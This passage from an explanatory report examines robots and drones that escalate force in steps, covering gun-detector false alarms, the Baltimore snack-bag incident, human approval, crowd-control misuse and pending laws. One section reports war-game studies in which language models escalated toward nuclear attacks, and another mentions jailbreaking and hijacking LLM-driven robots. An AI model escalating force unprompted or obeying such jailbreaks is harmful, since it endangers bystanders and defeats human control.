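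A robot may be able to tolerate attacks that an officer could not safely ignore, since a thrown bottle might put the officer in hospital but only dent the robot. A designer could therefore set a low threshold for using force in response to attacks on people and a very high one for attacks on the machine, or rule out force to protect the machine altogether. This would keep escalation from starting over damage to equipment, but it would not help if the person next attacked a guard standing beside the robot.

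### Warnings that people miss

In the model, each side can tell what the other is doing, but at military checkpoints that often wasn't true. In Rick Smith's story, the Marines shot at a speeding ambulance because they took a missed or misunderstood hand signal for an attack. In the model's terms, the driver's force was zero and the Marines responded as if it were close to 10.

There were many similar incidents. In 2010 Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, told troops that they had shot "an amazing number of people" at checkpoints and from convoys. As far as he knew, none of them had turned out to be a threat.

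Even when nearly everyone understands a warning, most of the drivers who fail to stop can be innocent. Suppose that 100,000 cars approach a checkpoint, that 10 of them carry attackers, and that every attacker ignores the signal to stop. If 2% of the innocent drivers miss the signal, about 2,000 of them will fail to stop. Soldiers who fire at every car that doesn't stop would fire at about 200 innocent drivers for each attacker. A warning shot across the road is harder to overlook, but a driver who can't tell where it came from might speed up to get away, and the soldiers would see that as further proof of an attack.

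The checkpoints are a better guide to a robot at a gate than to one in a school, because at a gate, as at a checkpoint, a stranger has to understand an order quickly, perhaps in a language they don't speak. The soldiers also had a reason to shoot early that a robot lacks, because a bomb in the car could kill them. A robot posted well ahead of the checkpoint could stop the car first, so that a bomb would destroy the robot instead of killing soldiers. But that position wouldn't help if the robot were still programmed to treat a driver who failed to stop as an attacker.

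## Can a machine judge when to raise or lower force?

A machine that raises and lowers its level of force by itself has to make at least six judgments about the person in front of it and update them as the person moves. Software is much better at some of these judgments than at others.

1. **Is there a weapon?** Many schools already run software that looks for visible guns in camera footage. It can find them: Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions one district whose system identified six real firearms. It also raises false alarms, and a camera can't see a pistol under a coat.
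2. **Who is holding it?** Omnilert, a Virginia company that says more than 600 schools use its technology, makes software that looks for the gun and does not use facial recognition, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* A plainclothes officer's pistol and an attacker's could therefore set off the same alarm, and a person would have to tell them apart.
3. **What does the person intend?** Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines a police drone searching an abandoned building for trespassers. It sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle and fires its Taser at her, but the two are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. People make such mistakes too. In Sweden, three officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.
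4. **Did the person understand the order?** Software can translate an order and transcribe a reply. If there is no reply, a deaf person, a terrified one and a defiant one may look the same on camera, because all of them are standing still.
5. **Has the person given up?** Raised hands and a dropped weapon are fairly simple things to look for. But force can hide the signal, because someone can't raise their hands while a Taser has locked their muscles, and someone with pepper spray in their eyes will probably cover their face.
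6. **Who else could get hurt?** Software can pick out people in plain view. It can't see a child behind a door, and pepper spray can drift around a corner that the camera can't see past.

A machine's mistakes about weapons are the easiest to count because a tester can check whether the person had one. The tester would have to know what the person was thinking to score the machine's guesses about intent or understanding.

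### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Gun detectors have the same problem as the checkpoints, where most of the drivers who fail to stop can be innocent. Suppose a school district's cameras record a million sightings of people in a week, and ten of them show someone with a gun. The detector catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other sightings. It will flag about 10 guns and about 1,000 phones, umbrellas and the like, so only 1% of its alarms are real. In general,

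share of alarms that are real = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where s is the share of guns the detector catches, f is the share of harmless sightings it flags, and b is the share of sightings that include a gun. Here b is 0.00001. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Most districts also see far fewer than ten guns a week. If just one gun a year passed the cameras, the same detector would raise about 52,000 false alarms for every real gun.

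Whether this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If someone only has to look at a video for a few seconds, a thousand false alarms may be acceptable for finding one gun, but nobody would spray a thousand students to stop one gunman. If people will accept at most K false alarms for each real gun detected, the highest acceptable f is Ksb / (1 − b). The table keeps s and b from the example and uses invented values of K.

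| What the alarm triggers | False alarms accepted per real gun (K) | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at the video | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| A drone asks what the person is holding | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Armed police come | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A drone uses pepper spray | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A gun fires | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million |

The detector in the example is accurate enough to start a video check, and just about accurate enough to start a conversation. It makes ten times too many mistakes to be used to summon armed police, and a hundred times too many to be used to trigger spray.

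A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match before the software flags anything, but it will miss more guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to spot the gunman's pistol before the first shots. No court has ruled on the claim. Because the harm from a missed gun or a false alarm differs so much from step to step, a graded machine would need a separate cutoff for each step, loose for a video check and very strict for spray.

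Some detectors aren't accurate enough even for the lowest step of a graduated response. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that switched off a Wi-Fi-based system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

Maryland's inspector general for education found that in Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring service, which includes human reviewers, filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would need police. A lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

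### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was sitting outside with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what followed:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert to the district.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and canceled it.
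- **7:17.** The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23.** The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found the empty bag. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that there were eight guns. In November 2026 four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers, saying police had detained all four at gunpoint.

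The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip with something sticking out slightly past his fingers. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colors of the bag and the way Allen held it. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Such a score may reflect only how much an object in an image looks like a gun, without accounting for how rarely students carry one.

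The district's safety staff correctly canceled the alert within two minutes, but the principal didn't notice the cancellation until after the police had cleared the school grounds. The principal had opened the alert on a phone, paused the video and zoomed in. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reports.

Fifteen people had received the alert. Any one recipient can raise the response, but a cancellation has to reach all of them. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of missing the cancellation, the chance that at least one of 15 will miss it is 54%. With three recipients, the chance is 14%. Charles County, another Maryland district, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, and its head of school security says the district has had no false positives.

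The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still suspects bias. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white, which the finding about the software doesn't cover.

In this case the machine could only send a message, and the harm came from people acting on it. A machine with pepper spray would leave people less time to correct a mistake. The school drones described earlier are supposed to incapacitate an attacker within about a minute of the alarm, while Baltimore County's staff needed up to two minutes to determine that there was no attacker. The drone pilots would have live video, which should help, but they would have to decide faster than the Baltimore County staff did.

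### Language models in simulated crises

A designer could also let a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, read a description of the scene and choose the step. Most tests of how these models choose among graded options have them make decisions for countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early test of five language models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, but didn't show the models the scores. All five models escalated at first, even when no country had attacked another, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In the peaceful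 scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear attack, and the other two models with safety training chose one in about 0.2% of actions or less. A version of GPT-4 without that training chose one about 7% of the time, and its output once gave the reason as "We have it! Let's use it."

Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar escalation in 12 newer models.

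*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing a force ladder. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, described in words without numbers. Eight were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. The models sometimes used less force than before, but none ever chose a concession, even when it was losing. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

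GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about giving a model a countdown, like the one in the timer-based warehouse program.

The models are also inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and chose to use them less than 2% of the time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts. On 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

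Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it chose both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have been more consistent or more restrained.

Instructions can reduce escalation a lot. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game designed by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, ten times per setting. Removing almost all randomness from the model's word choice cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, and it launched no nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. That conclusion seems too strong after tests on one model,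 especially since the model still escalated somewhat under every setting. But the results mean that a bad score in a war game may reflect a careless prompt as much as the model itself.

#### Would a model treat a trespasser like a rival state?

A drone probably wouldn't escalate the way the models did in these games, or at least the games can't show that it would. A country that backs down may lose territory and look weak to other rivals, which is almost exactly the reason Claude gave for escalating in one of Payne's games, but a drone that backs away from a trespasser loses very little. It can also wait for the police, while a state has no police to call. And police are legally required to use no more force than is necessary or reasonable, while the simulated leaders pursued national goals.

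Judging force is also harder on the street than in the games. The software gave each model an accurate description of its opponent's actions, but a drone has to work out what a stranger is doing from shaky video of their hands. A model that chooses sensibly when given an accurate description could still choose badly if it misreads the video.

Some of these weaknesses could carry over to robots because they don't depend on nuclear weapons. A model that changes its answer when asked the same question again would treat two identical trespassers differently. Jensen and colleagues also found that changing only the country in a scenario moved the average rate of nuclear choices from about 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. They caution that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate. An equivalent test for a security robot would change only the person's race, age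 or neighborhood, and differences in its responses would be much harder to defend.

Tests closer to policing have mostly examined questions other than when to use force. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions based on Korean police manuals, which the models could not see. The models did poorly, particularly at fact-based recommendations. But most of the questions concerned investigations and procedure, so the result provides little evidence about when a model would use force. *DeEscalWild* (2026) is a more useful source for studying force. It contains 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, taken from online videos, and was built to help small language models run practice conversations for officers. Researchers could use the same encounters to test whether a model raises or lowers force at the right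 moments.

### When a person has to approve

A person who approves each use of force could catch many of these mistakes, but only by checking the machine's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who take advice from an AI may come to carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would in effect leave the AI in charge. The Georgia Tech findings give some support to this concern, since people there trusted a robot they had already seen make mistakes.

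Baltimore County's experience is mixed. Omnilert's monitoring service rejected 96% of what the software flagged, so its reviewers were not simply approving everything. Yet within seconds they "verified" the picture of Allen, which the software had wrongly flagged, and passed it on. The district's staff took a minute or two and rejected it. The extra time may have helped, but the two groups also had different tasks. The company's reviewers were screening for anything that might be a gun, while the district's staff were deciding whether to involve the police.

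A second look at the same picture is also a weaker check than it seems. Omnilert's spokesperson said most people would still see a gun in the image even if they knew there wasn't one. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. If the company is right, ten reviewers might all have approved the alert, and asking Allen what he was holding would have been a better check.

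Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real gun. Human screeners have let guns through before. Education Week (2026) reports that Dallas school police blamed "human error" after a student walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day.

Frequent false alarms put pressure on reviewers to spend less time on each alarm. In the earlier example, the detector raises about 1,010 alarms a week. One person can review them in under an hour and a half at five seconds each, but needs about 25 hours at 90 seconds each. A company that wants to save money will be tempted to choose the five-second review, and the reviewer would still technically have approved everything.

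For approval to be a real check, an operator would need at least the following:

- **The video from before the alarm and the live picture.** A single enlarged frame hides how the object got into the person's hand and what they have done since.
- **The whole scene.** This includes bystanders, police officers and whatever is behind the person.
- **Sound in both directions.** The operator can then ask a question and hear whether the person understood.
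- **The current status of the alert.** A cancellation should replace the alert on every screen, so that nobody can act on the old one.
- **Time to form a view before seeing the machine's.** An operator who first sees "90% gun" will tend to look for a gun.
- **A safe default.** If the operator doesn't answer, the machine should not use force.

Asking a question and waiting for an answer takes perhaps 10 or 15 seconds. That may be too long if someone is already shooting, but in that case the operator can see and hear the shooting and has much less to work out. Hurrying is more dangerous when the threat is unclear, as with a student who may be holding a gun and hasn't threatened anyone.

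An owner can measure whether operators really check the system's alerts by mixing in planted mistakes, such as a recording of someone holding a phone that the system labels as a gun. The operators shouldn't know which alerts are tests, and the weapon must be disconnected during tests. Showing that an operator is reliable takes many tests, because one who rejected 300 planted mistakes in a row could still be approving about one in 100 mistakes.

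## How graded machines can be misused

Accurate software and careful operators reduce mistakes, but they don't help if the owner wants to gas a peaceful crowd, and the person choosing the weapon may not want to reduce harm. Graded force could make such misuse milder if it replaces deadlier force, or more common if it is used where no force would have been used otherwise.

### Crowd control

Israel's Border Police dropped tear gas from drones onto marchers in Gaza on March 30, 2018, at the start of months of protests along the border fence. A police spokesman called it one of the technology's first operational uses, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). Israel feared that the crowd would break through the fence and attack soldiers or nearby towns. A UN commission of inquiry acknowledged significant violence but found that the protests were civilian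 in nature.

The drones let the army drop gas farther away than it could fire it. According to the commission's detailed findings, published by the UN Human Rights Council, gas fired from the army's earth mounds didn't reach far enough, and the sea breeze tended to blow it back at the soldiers. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *The Gaza Strip and Israel* cites a foreign correspondent who saw a drone drop gas on a tent about 500 metres inside Gaza, where women and children were taking no part in the protest. The commission also found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital.

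The gas did not stop the shooting. Israeli forces killed 183 people with live ammunition at the protests in 2018 and injured 6,106 more, according to *The UN Independent Commission of Inquiry on the 2018 Gaza protests* (2019). Soldiers might have shot more people without the gas, though nobody can check that. But they had a milder option throughout and still used the harshest one thousands of times. Demonstrators blamed their growing aggression on the army's force, and Israel blamed its increased use of force on the demonstrators' burning kites and balloons.

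Israeli police began using the drones inside Israel in 2022, the kind of spread that opponents of armed robots predict. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights describe drones dropping gas on a Bedouin protest in the Negev that January, and on worshippers, some of them children and elderly people, during riots at the al-Aqsa mosque compound that spring.

In India, police in the state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching to Delhi on February 13, 2024. Some farmers had broken barricades and thrown stones, according to PTI's *Police lob teargas shells as farmers break Haryana barricades, pelt stones* (2024). *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border* (Nagpal and Rahar, 2024) reported at least 110 injured farmers at two sites, but police also used batons and water cannon, so the drones' share is unknown. Milder weapons hadn't replaced harsher ones. A rubber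 pellet hit a student in the eye within an hour of his arrival, while he was standing peacefully, according to a friend's account in the People's Archive of Rural India's *If we are not safe in our own state*.

The next day, farmers flew kites to tangle the drones and bring them down, according to The News Minute's *Protesting farmers fly kites to counter drones dropping tear gas shells*. A drone loaded with gas shells could be dangerous if it fell on a crowd, even if the operator had decided not to fire.

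#### The West Bank turrets

In 2022 the Israeli army put remote-controlled turrets over a checkpoint in Hebron and over the crowded Al-Arub refugee camp. The turrets can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army called this a test. It told the newspaper Haaretz that the Hebron system would not fire live rounds, and later that it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the test, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

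Soldiers choose the targets and the ammunition, and software tracks the target and times the shot. The Israeli army says this lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies autonomous weapons, agrees that better aim and a lack of emotion could reduce violence. But *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reports that residents of Al-Arub say the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly filled the camp with gas. A shopkeeper said they keep their windows and doors closed.

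Both accounts could be true. Good aim makes a sponge-tipped bullet safer, but it does little to protect people living downwind of tear gas. If soldiers skip the warning, as residents say, having a choice of weapons does not make their response graduated.

#### Chinese police robots

The People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force for riots and unrest, has imagined a riot squad made up entirely of robots. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* describes the scenario, set in a "New City" that closely resembles Taipei, the capital of Taiwan. Drones pick out agitators, robotic barriers hem in the crowd, and machines with nets and Tasers help to arrest the leaders. An AI runs the squad, but a person decides remotely whom to arrest. The rest of the crowd, leaderless and cut off from the internet, goes home.

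This squad is only a proposal. If it worked as planned, it might injure very few people while ending a protest the government had no right to end. A count of injuries would make it look like a success, so the formula used earlier to compare Tasers with guns misses much of the harm done by repression.

Robots also can't refuse an order. Chen's *Meet China's RoboCop* reports that a human-rights observer raised this worry in 2016 about AnBot, a Chinese prototype with a clamp and an electric shock device. The article, which Chinese Human Rights Defenders reposted, also cites a survey of more than 320 personnel who helped put down the 2009 riots in Xinjiang, many of whom suffered anxiety and depression afterwards. The survey shows that such work distresses people, but not that it makes them disobey. A person had to trigger AnBot's shock remotely, and that person could refuse. But a government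 can find ten willing operators more easily than a thousand willing officers.

The Chinese company Nexwise makes a police robot dog that can fire a net without an operator when someone raises a knife in front of it. The dog is trained for more than 200 scenarios, including suspicious or hostile behavior, according to *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026). Nexwise has sold such devices to 30 Chinese cities, and police used the dog at the 2025 National Games. The net was part of an expo demonstration, and it is unclear whether police let the dog fire by itself on patrol. A net does less harm than a bullet, but a government that counted holding up a banner as hostile behavior could use the same ability against protesters.

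### Punishment and forced obedience

Police and guards also use less-lethal weapons on people who threaten nobody, to make them obey or to punish them. Amnesty International's *Unregulated trade in law enforcement weapons fuelling protest violations* identifies 23 major producers whose equipment security forces have used unlawfully at protests in 25 countries. These were ordinary weapons, such as batons and tear gas, used by people rather than robots.

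The closest precedent for using a robot to punish people is a device fixed to a prisoner's body that gives an electric shock by remote control. Researchers found companies promoting such devices, according to Amnesty International's *Abuse of protesters and prisoners highlights urgent need to regulate torture tools* (2020). A robot could shock someone who wears no device. Amnesty International (2023) warns that autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones used in policing, could undermine the ban on torture. There is no well-documented case of anyone using a robot this way, so the concern is based on what people have done with other equipment.

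A weapon that causes few injuries makes such abuse easier to deny. At the rates Petersen and colleagues estimated, punishing 100 people with batons or other impact weapons would put about 16 in hospital, while pepper spray would put about 4 there. If guards found spray so convenient that they punished 400 people with it, an inspector checking hospital records would still find about 16 cases, even though 300 more people had suffered.

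A force ladder can also provide an excuse for abuse. Suppose a guard orders a prisoner to stand facing a wall for an hour, and the prisoner sits down. The robot repeats the order, sounds a siren and sprays him. Its log lists an order, a warning and a refusal, which looks like proper procedure unless someone asks why he had to stand there. Few people would accept the same excuse for a shooting, so graded force probably makes this kind of misuse more common, though each use does less harm.

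Machines can also repeat a mild step very often. Chinese traffic robots have issued 170,000 warnings, according to eWeek's *China's Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*. They carry no gun, according to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). If a future model sprayed one in every 1,000 people it warned, 170,000 warnings would lead to 170 sprayings.

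### Armed machines in private hands

PaintCam Eve, a home security camera from a Slovenian startup, escalates its use of force in steps. It tells a stranger to leave, waits for a set time and then fires paintballs, according to Government Technology's *What could go wrong with a paintball-shooting smart security camera?*. Owners can choose tear gas pellets instead. The company showed the device at the CES technology fair in January 2025, and Uncrate's *PaintCam Eve Paintball Security System* reported that it had met its crowdfunding goal, though that doesn't establish that any customer has received one.

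The camera has the same flaw as the timer-based warehouse drone. Facial recognition can detect that a visitor isn't on the owner's list, but a burglar, a courier and a neighbor's child looking for a ball may all be missing from that list. The owner may be asleep or away when the camera fires. Few homeowners would want an automatic rifle over the door, but paint sounds like a joke, so in this case the mild option seems likely to lead to force where there would have been none.

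Security companies are another market. Tay reports that Nexwise is in talks with private security providers in Malaysia. A shopping center that bought a net-firing robot might use it on shoplifters or on teenagers who refuse to leave.

Giving a robot milder options makes no difference to someone who wants to kill. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that in a debate on a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, a legislator cited a Tennessee man arrested in 2024 while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager imprisoned for planning to bomb a Pride parade with a drone. Neither plan depended on a milder option. The bill would also ban using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people, and a siren or a net may be enough for those purposes.

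### Takeover by outsiders

In September 2025 two security researchers disclosed a flaw that let outsiders take complete control of several robot dogs and humanoids made by Unitree, a Chinese company. A hacked robot could compromise others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped responding in July. After they went public, the company said it had completed most of the fixes. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, and one of the researchers said the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

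People can also talk some robots that run on language models into harmful acts, as Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes. That work is from 2024, and newer models may be harder to persuade. But in December 2025, the Chaos Communication Congress' *Skynet Starter Kit* reported that researchers had again taken over a Unitree humanoid, partly through its AI agent. Researchers carried out all of these demonstrations on general-purpose robots, not armed police machines.

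A force ladder written in software gives little protection if someone hijacks the robot. An attacker with complete control can switch off the waiting times, the step-down rule and the operator's approval. They can't remotely change what the robot carries, so the possible harm depends on its harshest weapon, however rarely the owner meant to use it. A hijacked robot with only pepper spray is much less dangerous than one that also has a gun. But if spray makes armed robots acceptable in schools and shops, there will be more robots to hijack, and a single flaw could affect a whole fleet.

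### Guns and officers are misused too

Supporters of graded machines can reply that people already commit all these abuses without robots. Soldiers with rifles did nearly all the killing at the Gaza protests. A government determined to clear a square will use whatever it has, and the crowd is better off if that is gas. Amnesty International's *The Human Rights Impact of Less Lethal Weapons* documents the use of these weapons in torture but still accepts that developing them is important.

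This reply is weaker where fear of the consequences kept the owner from using a gun. Killing protesters can bring sanctions, mutinies and bigger protests, while gas from a drone may barely make the news. A government that could not risk shooting protesters every week might therefore be able to gas them that often.

Supporters also point out that a machine can record what it does. The Israeli army says its turrets improve supervision of soldiers, and a log of every command and shot would be better evidence than an officer's memory. In Baltimore County, timestamps helped investigators work out how a canceled alert about a snack bag still led to police pointing guns at a student.

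But the owner usually controls the recordings. The UN commission on Gaza had drone footage, more than 8,000 documents and 325 interviews, but Israel never answered the commission's repeated requests for information and access, so more detailed logs on an army server would not have helped. A homeowner whose armed camera shoots a courier could delete the video. Records are much more likely to expose abuse if the machine automatically sends a copy to someone outside the owner's control, and if that copy includes the minutes before the first warning.

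## Which rules and supervision exist, and do they work?

No national law in the United States sets out when police may use force through a robot. Aviation rules, state bills, city votes and police manuals each cover part of the question, and they differ on whether a machine with pepper spray counts as armed. A few states ban weaponized drones, and Congress banned the most dangerous ones in 2018. Guariglia therefore exaggerates slightly in writing that lawmakers and residents are realizing that no laws protect them from armed police robots.

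### The federal drone ban

Section 363 of a 2018 US aviation law forbids flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached. *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines this as anything that is used to cause, or could readily cause, death or serious injury. The FAA can fine an operator up to $25,000 per violation, but it can also authorize exceptions.

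The ban clearly covers a drone with a gun but probably not one with pepper spray. A drone with a Taser is a borderline case, because Tasers can kill but rarely do. The ban doesn't cover ground robots. FAA rules generally don't apply indoors, so it may not cover a drone that never leaves a school building. The ban hasn't kept pepper-spray drones out of Florida's schools.

In May 2025, eleven members of Congress proposed a trial of less-lethal police drones in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*. Senator Jim Justice introduced an almost identical bill in April 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*). Neither bill had left committee by June, according to LegiScan's *US SB4309* (2026).

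Both bills cover only an active shooter, meaning someone who is trying to kill people with a gun or explosives and will remain a threat unless someone uses force at once. A student with a knife wouldn't qualify, and nearly every use would be substitution. Police would also have to operate the drone, which would rule out the private pilots who fly the school drones from Austin.

The bills are less strict about the weapon itself. It counts as nonlethal if it is meant to incapacitate people while minimizing deaths and permanent injuries, and if its effects are meant to be reversible. Because this definition depends on what the designer intended rather than on the harm the weapon has caused, rubber bullets could qualify despite their poor safety record. The bills also reaffirm the 2018 ban, which uses the federal definition of a dangerous weapon, but they allow weapons that may meet that definition.

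A bad trial result might not keep the drones from being approved, because the FAA would have to start writing an approval procedure within 60 days of reporting to Congress, whatever it had found. Senator Jim Justice's office already describes a wider use than the bill allows. It mentions hostage events, but the bill covers a hostage-taker only if he is trying to kill someone.

### San Francisco's vote and reversal

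A California law, AB 481, requires police to list their military-style equipment and seek approval from elected officials to use it. Har and Lauer report that this law prompted San Francisco's 2022 vote to let police kill with robots, and that Oakland was the only other city to have discussed robots publicly under it. The law covers remotely piloted vehicles, armed or unarmed, so police also need approval for a robot with pepper spray.

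In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Police Chief William Scott welcomed the supervisors' vote to let police robots use deadly force as a sign of "overwhelming support". The supervisors reversed it a week later. The Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) describes the second vote as unanimous, while EFF reports it as 8 to 3. Both report that the supervisors also sent the policy back to a committee, so they could still allow lethal robots later.

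AB 481 forced San Francisco's police to seek approval for lethal robots in public, which the Dallas police did not do before their 2016 robot bombing. The supervisors first approved the request, even though the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group, had campaigned against lethal robots for months, as it recounts in ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*. They reversed their decision after a rally and worldwide news coverage. A request to use pepper spray would probably attract much less protest and coverage, so requiring public approval may protect people less well against mild force than against bombs.

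### Bills in California, Massachusetts and New York

State lawmakers have mostly refused to treat less-lethal weapons differently from guns. The table is based on CalMatters' *AB 2681*, GovBuddy's *SB 93* (2026), the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) and Legilist's *S 3049*.

| Bill | Could police use an armed robot on a person? | Are spray and impact weapons covered? | Maximum penalty, first offence | Outcome |
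|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2681 | No | Yes | $2,000 fine | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 93 | Yes, the bill exempts them | Yes, for private operators | $2,000 fine | Died in February 2026 |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | No | Yes | 5 years in prison | Passed the House in May 2026 |
| New York S 3049 | No | Probably, since it also covers unarmed robots that may injure | Not in the summary | In committee in January 2026 |

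The governor vetoed the first California bill because of its wide definition of a weapon. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he supported the bill's aim but wanted police to keep their less-lethal robots. Limiting the bill to lethal weapons would have met that objection. The follow-up bill, which died in committee, instead still covered less-lethal weapons but exempted everyone working for a government agency.

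Massachusetts went further than any other state, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. Under H.5444, police could use an armed robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to train and test for some of these tasks. The bill's ban on restraining people with a robot has no exception for police, so it would cover what the Lubbock police did to a fleeing suspect.

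The bill has gaps. It may not cover a drone that rams someone, because the drone may carry no separate weapon and restrains nobody. EFF wants laws to name "kinetic strikes" for this reason. The exception for property would also permit an explosive charge against a wall with someone behind it, like the charge that collapsed a roof in Maine. And a fixed camera that fires paintballs may not be a robot under the bill, which covers devices capable of movement.

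The bill originally set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, but the House later voted for prison terms of at least 18 months. Under that version, a hobbyist could go to prison for mounting a pepper-spray can on a drone, even if they never flew it near anyone.

The House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1, but at the end of August it was still in the Senate Ways and Means Committee, where it had been since May 21 (LegiScan, *MA H5444*). New rules let Massachusetts lawmakers hold formal sessions after July for bills in conference committees (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Those committees reconcile House and Senate versions, and the Senate had not passed a version of H.5444. Mintz had suggested another route, folding the bill into a larger economic package.

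New York has separate proposals for civilians and police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a 2025 state bill aimed at private owners, while S 3049 is aimed at police. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) describes an earlier New York City Council bill that would have stopped the city's police from using, or threatening to use, armed robots.

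The New York Police Department's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy from February, bans weapons on the department's three kinds of ground robot, including the 70-pound robot dog Digidog. It also forbids using the robots for routine patrol, crowd control or immobilizing a suspect. The operator must stay at the scene and keep control of the robot throughout, and a supervisor from a specialist unit may have to decide whether sending it is appropriate. The policy thus applies to unarmed robots some of the conditions that Axon's ethics board wanted for a Taser drone.

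The policy treats lethal and less-lethal weapons alike, but the department can change it. City law requires the department to publish an addendum when it adds a use, but does not give the city council a veto. A future commissioner could therefore permit pepper spray without a council vote.

### International standards

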